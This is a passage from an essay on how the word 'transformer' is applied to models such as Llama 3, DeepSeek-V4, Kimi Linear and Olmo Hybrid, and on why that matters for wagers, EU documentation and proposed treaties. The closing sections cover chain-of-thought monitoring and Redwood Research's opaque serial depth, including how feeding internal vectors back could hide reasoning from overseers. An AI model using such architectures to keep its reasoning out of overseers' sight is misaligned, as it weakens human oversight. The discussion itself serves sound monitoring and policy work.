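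The residual connections seem to matter less to the label than the softmax comparison. In Kimi K3, each layer draws selectively on earlier layers' outputs instead of adding them all equally. V4.1-Flash also changes how information passes from block to block. DeepLearning.AI and DeepSeek still call these models transformers.

### How much else changes

Perhaps people keep the name because GQA and MLA replace only one sub-layer and leave the rest of the block alone. But linear attention can replace the same sub-layer. Zhang and colleagues trained small models with different ratios of KDA to MLA layers, keeping the computing budget and training settings the same. Lower perplexity is better:

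| KDA layers per MLA layer | Perplexity on validation data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

If a model that changed only the attention sub-layer still counted as a transformer, all five models would be transformers, and so would a model with KDA in every layer. That position is consistent, but it leaves no reason for the dispute over whether hybrids are transformers.

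Someone could object that KDA changes more than one thing. It brings back recurrence and adds a short convolution over neighbouring tokens in each KDA layer, both of which the abstract of the 2017 paper excludes. Kimi Linear also has no position encoding in its MLA layers and relies on the KDA layers to track token order.

If we counted changes more strictly, however, V4.1-Flash would be hard to classify as a transformer. DeepSeek changed the attention, replaced the feed-forward layers with mixtures of experts, altered the residual connections, added a separate lookup memory and divided the stack into a causal encoder and a decoder. The result differs greatly from the 2017 model, but DeepSeek still calls it a transformer.

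Part of the reason may be that developers compare each new model with recent ones. The "small modifications" in Llama 3 are changes from Llama 2, not from the original transformer. *K2-Horizon* takes the depth, width and head settings of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. When each change is small, nobody has a strong reason to drop the name, even if the changes add up to a large difference. But the change from Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid is also small, since it affects only one kind of layer, and the Olmo Hybrid paper does stop using the name.

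### Converting trained models

Multi-head models can be converted to GQA or MLA with a short period of further training, which suggests another explanation. A converted model may remain a transformer because it keeps most of what it learned before the conversion.

*The Mamba in the Llama* (2024) shows that this test includes too much. It describes how to turn a trained transformer into a recurrent network based on Mamba. The parts of a state-space layer correspond to queries, keys and values, so the transformer's attention weights can be a useful starting point for the new layers. Distillation then trains the new model to imitate the old one, using examples of instructions and of preferred answers. The method needs relatively little computing power, and the converted model is nearly as accurate as the original in chat.

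If convertibility were enough to make a model a transformer, this Mamba model would be one, but its developers describe the result as a transfer of knowledge to "other architectures". Researchers have continued to distil transformers into hybrids, and *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) covers how to choose which layers to convert.

Requiring an exact conversion would exclude the distilled Mamba model, which only approximates the original. It would still include GQA, since copying the shared matrices converts it exactly. But DeepSeek-V3 normalises its latent vectors, so its layers have no exact equivalent in the 2017 form. The stricter test would therefore exclude DeepSeek-V3, which almost everyone calls a transformer, over a detail that hardly anyone considers important.

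### Descent from the 2017 paper

GQA and MLA can also be clearly traced to the original transformer. Shazeer, who co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), derived MQA from multi-head attention, and GQA generalises MQA. DeepSeek kept the terms "query", "key" and "value" for MLA.

Some researchers use the word "transformer" even for models without any softmax attention. Descent helps to explain this habit, but the core-computation explanation doesn't. A paper on DeltaNet, for example, is titled *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*. Mamba-2 has similar equations, but Gu calls it a state-space model or linear attention, and contrasts such models with transformers.

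Tan and colleagues also say that they assign each method to a chapter partly by its "lineage". They separate linear attention, which reformulates attention, from state-space models, which derive from dynamical systems.

But designs can have more than one ancestor. The paper that introduced Gated DeltaNet is subtitled *Improving Mamba2 with Delta Rule*, although DeltaNet came from work on linear transformers. KDA extends Gated DeltaNet, so Kimi Linear descends from both Mamba2 and linear transformers, and it is unsurprising that people disagree about its label.

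Descent alone can't make a model a transformer, though. The distilled Mamba model takes its starting weights directly from a transformer, so it is more closely related to that transformer than most transformers are to each other. Descent also doesn't show how much a design can change before it needs a new name.

### Resemblance to clear examples

All these explanations assume that a model is called a transformer because of some particular feature or relationship. Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned this kind of assumption in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He compared board games, card games and ball games and found no feature that all games share, only many overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and gait that recur among members of a family. People can learn the word "game" from examples, without a definition.

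Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, developed a related idea for scientific categories such as biological species. He described a category as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some process keeps them together. No single property is required for membership. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger, and shared ancestry and interbreeding help explain why most tigers have stripes.

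For transformers, the cluster could include softmax attention in every layer, feed-forward sub-layers, residual connections, parallel training, a memory that grows during generation, and descent from the 2017 model. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 have all of these. BERT and models with a sliding window in every layer lack the growing memory but have nearly everything else. Mamba also trains in parallel, but it has no growing memory and its central operation is not attention.

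Boyd's version requires some process that keeps the properties together. One plausible candidate is the need to run on parallel hardware, which Abbott and Zardini (2026) argue in *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* restricts the range of practical architectures. Another is that developers copy settings that already work, as the *K2-Horizon* team did with Qwen3.

Abbott and Zardini point out that researchers describe architectures informally, with a mix of notation, code and hand-drawn diagrams. So many people probably learn what a transformer is from well-known examples, and judge new models by how closely they resemble those examples.

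The weakness of this explanation is that it can fit almost any verdict, because people can weigh similarities differently. Gu argues that modern recurrent models are much more like each other than like softmax attention. That is reasonable when comparing how models store earlier text, but in diagrams of whole models, Olmo Hybrid looks much more like Olmo 3 than like a pure Mamba model.

Resemblance explains the usage better if the softmax comparison counts for more than the other features. Models with GQA or MLA then still closely resemble the original transformer, because every layer computes that comparison. A hybrid computes it in only some layers but keeps most of the other features, so reasonable people can disagree about whether the resemblance is close enough to call it a transformer. This combination of resemblance and core computation fits actual usage better than any of the other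 explanations alone.

### The advantages of a familiar name

Developers also have practical reasons to use a familiar name. Engineers can infer from it that much of what they know will still apply and that existing software may work. Zhang and colleagues present Kimi Linear as a "drop-in replacement for full attention architectures" and say that it needs no changes to the usual caching and scheduling interfaces. In its announcement of K3, however, Kimi says that KDA poses "new challenges for conventional prefix caching", the reuse of stored results when requests begin with the same text, and that the team wrote new code to support it.

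But a familiar name isn't always an advantage, since a company that wants to look innovative may prefer to emphasise what is new, as Moonshot does with KDA. Incentives also don't explain why surveys and competing developers, who gain nothing from a particular model's success, agree that models using GQA and MLA are transformers.

Incentives may have more influence on the names of hybrids. *Olmo Hybrid* argues that hybrids are better than transformers, which is easier to argue if the two have different names. *Chimera* improves on diffusion transformers, an established type of image model, so keeping the name makes its purpose clear. This is a guess, since neither paper states a motive for its choice of name.

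### Which conclusions carry over

Names like "transformer" are also useful because they let people apply what they know about one model to another. Some results about multi-head models automatically apply to GQA models, which are multi-head models with repeated matrices. For example, a proof that no multi-head model of a certain size can solve a problem also covers GQA models of that size, though it has to allow for RoPE if the GQA model uses it. MLA has to be checked separately because of its normalisation step.

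Proofs about the limits of transformers don't carry over to hybrids in this way. Transformers are known to be weak at state tracking, which means following a situation through a series of changes, such as working out which cup hides a ball after many swaps. *Olmo Hybrid* says that transformers can't represent such tasks robustly, and gives this as a reason for adding recurrent layers. It also identifies problems, related to code evaluation, that hybrids can express but neither transformers nor Gated DeltaNet can express alone.

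These are theoretical results about idealised models. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads* notes that one of the limits in *Olmo Hybrid* depends on an unproven conjecture, and that the analysis doesn't let the models write out intermediate steps. Its own limits don't depend on the conjecture. There is also some practical evidence. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the hybrid improved on Olmo 3 by 14.1% at a length of 64,000 tokens.

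Other knowledge about transformers does apply to hybrids. Their softmax layers can still look up individual tokens, and the caches of those layers still grow unless a window limits them. Someone who studies retrieval or plans memory for a data centre therefore has a reason to group most hybrids with transformers, though a researcher who studies the limits of what transformers can compute has a reason to keep them apart. Both would count models that use GQA or MLA as transformers.

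## Writing a definition that gives the intended verdicts

Anyone who writes a definition of "transformer" for practical use already knows how to classify the clear cases. BERT, GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models should count, along with the 2017 model that had only one head, and Mamba should not. The writer has to choose how to classify hybrids. It is harder to find wording that classifies all these models as intended and will still classify next year's models sensibly.

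### Four forms compared

People have used four main forms of definition. Here is an example of each:

- A strict list: a transformer is a stack of blocks, each with a position-wise feed-forward network and attention in which every head has its own query, key and value matrices.
- A list with permitted variations: Barnett's forecasting rules, which require multi-head self-attention, feed-forward networks and positional encoding, but allow many changes to them.
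- A functional definition: a transformer is a neural network in which more than half of the layers that mix positions use softmax attention, so that each query determines how much the layer takes from separate entries for different parts of the text.
- Expert judgement: a transformer is any model that a knowledgeable judge recognises as one, as in Gao's question on Manifold.

| Model | Usual verdict | Strict list | Barnett's list | Functional definition | Expert judgement |
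|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Yes | No | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| 2017 model with one head | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid, one attention layer in four | Disputed | No | Yes | No | Probably |
| Mamba | No | No | Probably not | No | Probably not |

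The strict list rejects Llama 3 and both DeepSeek models, so it doesn't match how people currently use the word "transformer". Expert judgement matches usage in every clear case, but this is little evidence in its favour, because usage consists of such judgements. Its drawback is that nobody can be sure whether an unusual model counts as a transformer without asking an expert.

The functional definition also classifies the clear cases correctly, and anyone who can see the architecture can apply it. It excludes the hybrid only because of the words "more than half". If it required just one attention layer, the hybrid would count as a transformer.

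Even counting layers can be difficult. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* describes GLM-5.4, a November 2026 model that runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, for a total of 106 layer applications per token. GLM-5.4 uses MLA, so its classification is clear. But if a hybrid with 12 attention layers and 16 recurrent layers ran only its attention layers twice, attention would make up 43% of its layers and 60% of its layer applications. The definition would have to specify which to count.

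### Barnett's clauses one by one

Barnett's rules, on Manifold, accept "any combination of the modifications and alterations listed". The table shows which models benefit from each clause.

| Clause | What it allows | Models that benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | Kernelized attention | Models with linear attention |
| 2b | Sparse attention, low-rank approximation and similar methods | DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Llama 3 |
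| 2c | Variations in the multi-head mechanism | Llama 3, perhaps the one-head model |
| 3a | Leaving out the encoder or the decoder | GPT-2, Llama 3, BERT |
| 3b | Gating and attention routing | DeepSeek-V4, whose indexer selects entries |
| 3c | Memory or state layers, recurrent connections | Hybrids |
| 3d | Convolutions beside or instead of fully connected layers | Kimi Linear, which has short convolutions |
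| 3e | Recurrent and other layers in combination with self-attention | Hybrids |
| 3f | Decoding many tokens in parallel | Diffusion language models |
| 4a, 4b | Other activation functions and normalisation | Llama 3 |
| 4c | Other connections between layers | DeepSeek-V4 |
| 4d | Other positional encodings | Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and V4 |
| 4e | Other training algorithms | Any model with a newer optimiser |
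| 5 | External tools, search and retrieval | Models that search the web |

The allowance for low-rank approximation is the most useful for MLA. A matrix has low rank if most of its columns are mixtures of a few others. Ignoring normalisation, the compression and expansion of the content keys in DeepSeek-V3 act like a single matrix with 16,384 columns, of which at most 512 are independent. The allowance also helps GQA. Copying Llama 3 70B's shared key matrices for every query head gives a matrix with 8,192 columns, of which at most 1,024 are independent.

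The clause doesn't fit MLA perfectly, because it covers "approximation techniques to compute self-attention". DeepSeek trained V3 with MLA from the start, so the layer doesn't approximate anything. A strict reader could reject MLA for that reason, though Barnett also accepts other methods that keep "a similar mathematical form", as MLA does.

DeepSeek-V4 requires a slightly more generous reading of the definition. Its CSA layers select a limited number of entries, which is sparse attention. Its HCA layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry, so a query can't give one token in a merged block more weight without raising the others too. Apart from the latest tokens, which keep their own entries, a query has only ten weights to set in a text of 1,280 tokens. The full table of weights between tokens therefore has low rank, and the clause arguably applies.

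The same list lets in much more than these models. The clause on recurrent layers sets no minimum share of attention, so a model with one attention layer and 99 recurrent ones could qualify. The clause on kernelized attention admits linear attention, and clause 3c allows state layers and recurrent connections. A designer could therefore take linear attention's running total $S_t$, leave out the denominator and let the old state fade (with $\varphi$ already applied to the keys):

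$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}$$

This is essentially the update in Mamba-2. A model that combines it with feed-forward layers and a positional encoding would arguably meet the definition, even without any softmax attention. Barnett could still reject the model, because the kernelized version must retain "the core self-attention functionality". But deciding what that functionality is requires the kind of judgement the list was meant to replace.

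A literal reader could reject Kimi Linear because its attention layers have no positional encoding. The rules could therefore exclude a model that has softmax attention while admitting one that doesn't. One could defend Kimi Linear by arguing that its recurrent layers keep track of order, and that this is a variation in the method of encoding position.

### How repairs overshoot

Barnett wrote his clauses in advance, but the same thing happens when someone repairs a strict list after each failure. Llama 3 fails, so the writer allows heads to share keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 fails next, so the writer allows the layer to derive keys and values from a compressed vector. Then DeepSeek-V4 fails, and the writer allows one stored entry to represent several tokens.

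Each amendment is reasonable, but the last one doesn't limit how many tokens a layer may merge into one entry. A layer could merge the whole text so far and still comply. A softmax over a single entry always gives it a weight of 1, whatever the query, so the layer would pass on a running summary, as a recurrent network does, even though the list was supposed to exclude such layers.

A cap of 128 tokens per entry would fix this, but it would wrongly exclude a model that merged 256. Requiring the number of entries to keep growing would exclude models with a sliding window in every layer. The functional definition works better because it requires each query to choose among separate entries for different parts of the text. DeepSeek-V4 and the sliding-window models meet this requirement, but a model that keeps only a single summary doesn't.

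The functional definition may also need repair. If a developer replaced the softmax with another function of the same scores and changed nothing else, most people would probably still call the model a transformer, but the definition would exclude it. Writing "softmax or a similar function" would make the definition include linear attention again. A more precise repair is to allow any function that requires the layer to keep the entries separate. This excludes linear attention, which can add the entries up in advance and discard them.

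### Could hybrids decide the wager?

The Rush–Frankle wager falls due on 1 January 2027. If a hybrid were the best language model on that date, the wording of the wager would matter, as would the wording of several related questions.

| Question | Probability of yes | Answer if a hybrid were best |
|---|---|---|
| Will a "Transformer-like model" lead on 1 January 2027? (Manifold's copy of the wager) | 64% in April 2026 | Probably yes, but the rules don't say |
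| Will "transformer models" lead on 1 January 2027? (Metaculus) | 98% in November 2026 | Unclear |
| Will the best multimodal model at the end of 2027 be "transformer-like"? (Barnett) | 63% in September 2025 | Yes |
| Will transformers lose their dominant position before 2028? (Manifold) | 16% in February 2026 | No |
| Will there be a significant advance in frontier architecture by the end of 2026? (Manifold) | 22% and 39% at different times | Yes, if the model is also much better in some important way |

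The 64% and 98% figures are seven months apart, and the leading model on a given date becomes easier to predict as the date approaches. Gao's question about 2026 stood at 97% in December 2025, when it had only weeks to run. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that forecasters see a difference between "Transformer-like" and "transformer".

On the Manifold copy of the wager, someone asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which combines Mamba layers with transformer layers. According to the reply, transformers combined with supporting components, such as retrieval, would count if those components wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. This leaves it unclear whether hybrids count, because Mamba layers do much of the processing in a hybrid and are hard to call supporting components.

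In a comment on Manifold's question about architectural advances, one trader pointed to Nvidia's Nemotron-H, which replaces 92% of its attention layers with Mamba-2 blocks. The trader said the model matches leading transformers on several benchmarks at three times the speed, but put the chance of a yes at only 35%, because a hybrid would have to do as well at the largest scale.

The wager is about "most benchmarked tasks", so it also matters which tasks hybrids are better at. Ai2, the institute that developed Olmo, compared its hybrid with a transformer token by token. The hybrid was strongest on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on tokens that depend on following the situation, such as the right pronoun for a person. Its advantage almost disappeared when the next token repeated something earlier in the text. A hybrid's lead could therefore depend on how many benchmarks test copying rather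 than comprehension.

In practice, secrecy may prevent anyone from applying the rules. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* quotes a rare public statement about a leading company's architecture, in which OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A hybrid could fit that description as easily as an ordinary transformer, so the statement doesn't help settle any of these questions.

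### What official documents ask

In the European Union, developers may have to describe their architectures to the authorities. The AI Act requires documentation of general-purpose models, and the Transparency Chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) provides a form for it. Companies that sign the code commit to keeping this documentation up to date. The commitment doesn't cover free, open-source models that pose no systemic risk, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

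The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* asks for "a general description of the model architecture, e.g. a transformer architecture", and recommends 20 words. A second field asks for the key design specifications and the reasons for them in about 100 words. The form asks for much more detail elsewhere, including 400 words on the training process and the number of parameters to two significant figures.

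The form doesn't need to define "transformer", because the word is only an example of an answer, and a developer of a state-space model would fill in the same fields. The short answer is less useful to a company that wants to build on the model, because "mixture-of-experts transformer" fits models with very different caches. Such companies receive the architecture field, but only the authorities receive the longer description of the design.

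In its model card for V4, DeepSeek (2026) fills in fields that resemble those on the EU form, though it doesn't say there that it is following the form. The entry under "Model architecture" is about 100 words long and doesn't include the word "transformer". It describes a mixture-of-experts language model with a "Hybrid Attention Architecture", altered residual connections and an optimiser called Muon.

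An official who searched such documents for the word "transformer" would miss V4, although DeepSeek calls it one elsewhere. A search for "hybrid" would find it, but for the wrong reason, since V4 combines two kinds of softmax attention and has no recurrent layers. DeepSeek also uses "architecture" loosely enough to include Muon, which was used to train the model and isn't part of the finished network. Barnett uses the word just as loosely when he lists training algorithms among his permitted changes.

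### Proposals to restrict new architectures

A loose term does little harm on a form, but it could do more in a rule that forbids research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, propose such a rule in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft would ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations. Runs above $10^{22}$ would need approval from inspectors and could use only techniques on an "AI Technique Whitelist" maintained by an international technical body. The list would apply to everyone, so an architecture designed by an AI system would also have to be on it.

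The draft also restricts research into improvements to training methods that would significantly increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required to develop such systems". *Article VIII* of a similar draft treaty, published with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is broader and restricts improvements to "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". The definitions in that treaty's *Article II* include AI architectures among the methods covered.

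Scher and colleagues don't include "transformer" among the 20 terms they define. They mention the transformer as an example of the kind of progress they want to prevent, citing an estimate that it cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. They say they avoid a narrow definition of AI because researchers might respond to a ban on machine learning by inventing methods that the ban doesn't technically cover.

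Other proposals classify architectures by what they let a model do without writing it down. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read this chain of thought (CoT) for signs of trouble. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers to "prefer architectures that require CoTs for serial reasoning", other things being equal. It names transformers and mixtures of experts as standard architectures of this kind.

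*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* considers voluntary agreements, domestic policy and international agreements as ways to keep such architectures in use. One of the paper's authors writes in the blog post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that the main concern is "novel architectures that don't use CoT at all". An example is a model that passes whole internal vectors back to its first layer instead of a single token.

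Redwood Research, which studies the risks of AI systems, has turned this concern into a measurement. Its opaque serial depth counts the longest chain of computation steps that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a text of $n$ tokens, the depth is roughly

$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 17\right)$$

The logarithms appear because a chip can sum many numbers by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, so its depth on a text of 131,072 tokens is about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880.

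Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that AI companies report the depths of their most capable models and let outside experts check the evidence. A new architecture that greatly increased the depth could trigger an extra review, whatever its developer called it.

None of these texts uses a definition of "transformer" to mark its boundary. This avoids disputes over GQA and MLA but creates others about what counts as a dramatic saving or a significant increase.

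### Would MLA need approval?

Suppose a government required a permit to train any model except "transformers with multi-head attention", and a company wanted to replace GQA with MLA in its next model. On the several-heads reading, both designs qualify and the company needs no permit. On the strict reading, it already needed a permit for GQA. Switching to MLA would arguably make the model more compliant, because MLA gives each head its own content keys and values and so comes closer to the 2017 formula.

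The strict reading would also have required a permit for almost every open model released after March 2024, because the survey by Tan and colleagues lists no later release with the original form of multi-head attention. The government would be reviewing routine work on memory use under a rule meant for new architectures.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the answer would depend mostly on the amount of training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. Converting Llama 2 7B to MLA with 6 billion tokens therefore takes about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a fortieth of the level at which approval begins. If the larger Llama 3 models needed the same 0.3% of their original training, or about 47 billion tokens, the draft would treat them differently:

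| Model converted to MLA | Operations | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ | No approval needed |
| Llama 3 70B | $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ | Approval needed, and MLA must be on the whitelist |
| Llama 3 405B | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | Banned |

The last row follows from a separate limit of $10^{23}$ operations on further training of existing models. The change to the attention layer is the same in all three cases.

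Whether the rules restrict research on MLA is a separate question. MLA mainly saves memory during use and doesn't dramatically reduce training computation, so Scher and colleagues' wording probably wouldn't cover it. The broader draft restricts improvements in the efficiency of "use", which covers both MLA and GQA if read literally. An official body would then have to decide whether to ban the research or only monitor it.

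A broad rule has an advantage because efficiency gains can matter for safety. Scher and colleagues worry that more efficient methods would let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, which are easier to hide. A smaller cache also makes text generation more efficient, and developers use generated text in some kinds of training. Someone who thinks a single mistake could be catastrophic will accept many unnecessary reviews to avoid one loophole.

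A strict rule about multi-head attention wouldn't close the most worrying loophole. Llama 3 70B could be modified to reason by feeding its internal vectors back into its first layer 1,000 times before it writes a word. Its attention layers would stay the same, so any list that includes Llama 3 because of its attention would also include the modified model, but its opaque serial depth would rise from about 6,900 to 6.9 million. By contrast, replacing GQA with MLA should change the depth only slightly, because the number of key-value heads doesn't appear in the formula and MLA adds at most a few short steps per layer.

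The measurement can also raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because its altered residual connections repeat a small normalisation step many times. Each series of repeats adds about 100 to the depth, and each of the 61 layers has two, which adds about 12,200 in total. These calculations work on only 16 numbers at a time and have no learned parameters, so they can't do hidden reasoning. Redwood Research calls the result a flaw in its definition and suggests letting companies argue for exceptions. That would reintroduce expert judgement, but only for the few models that the measurement flags.
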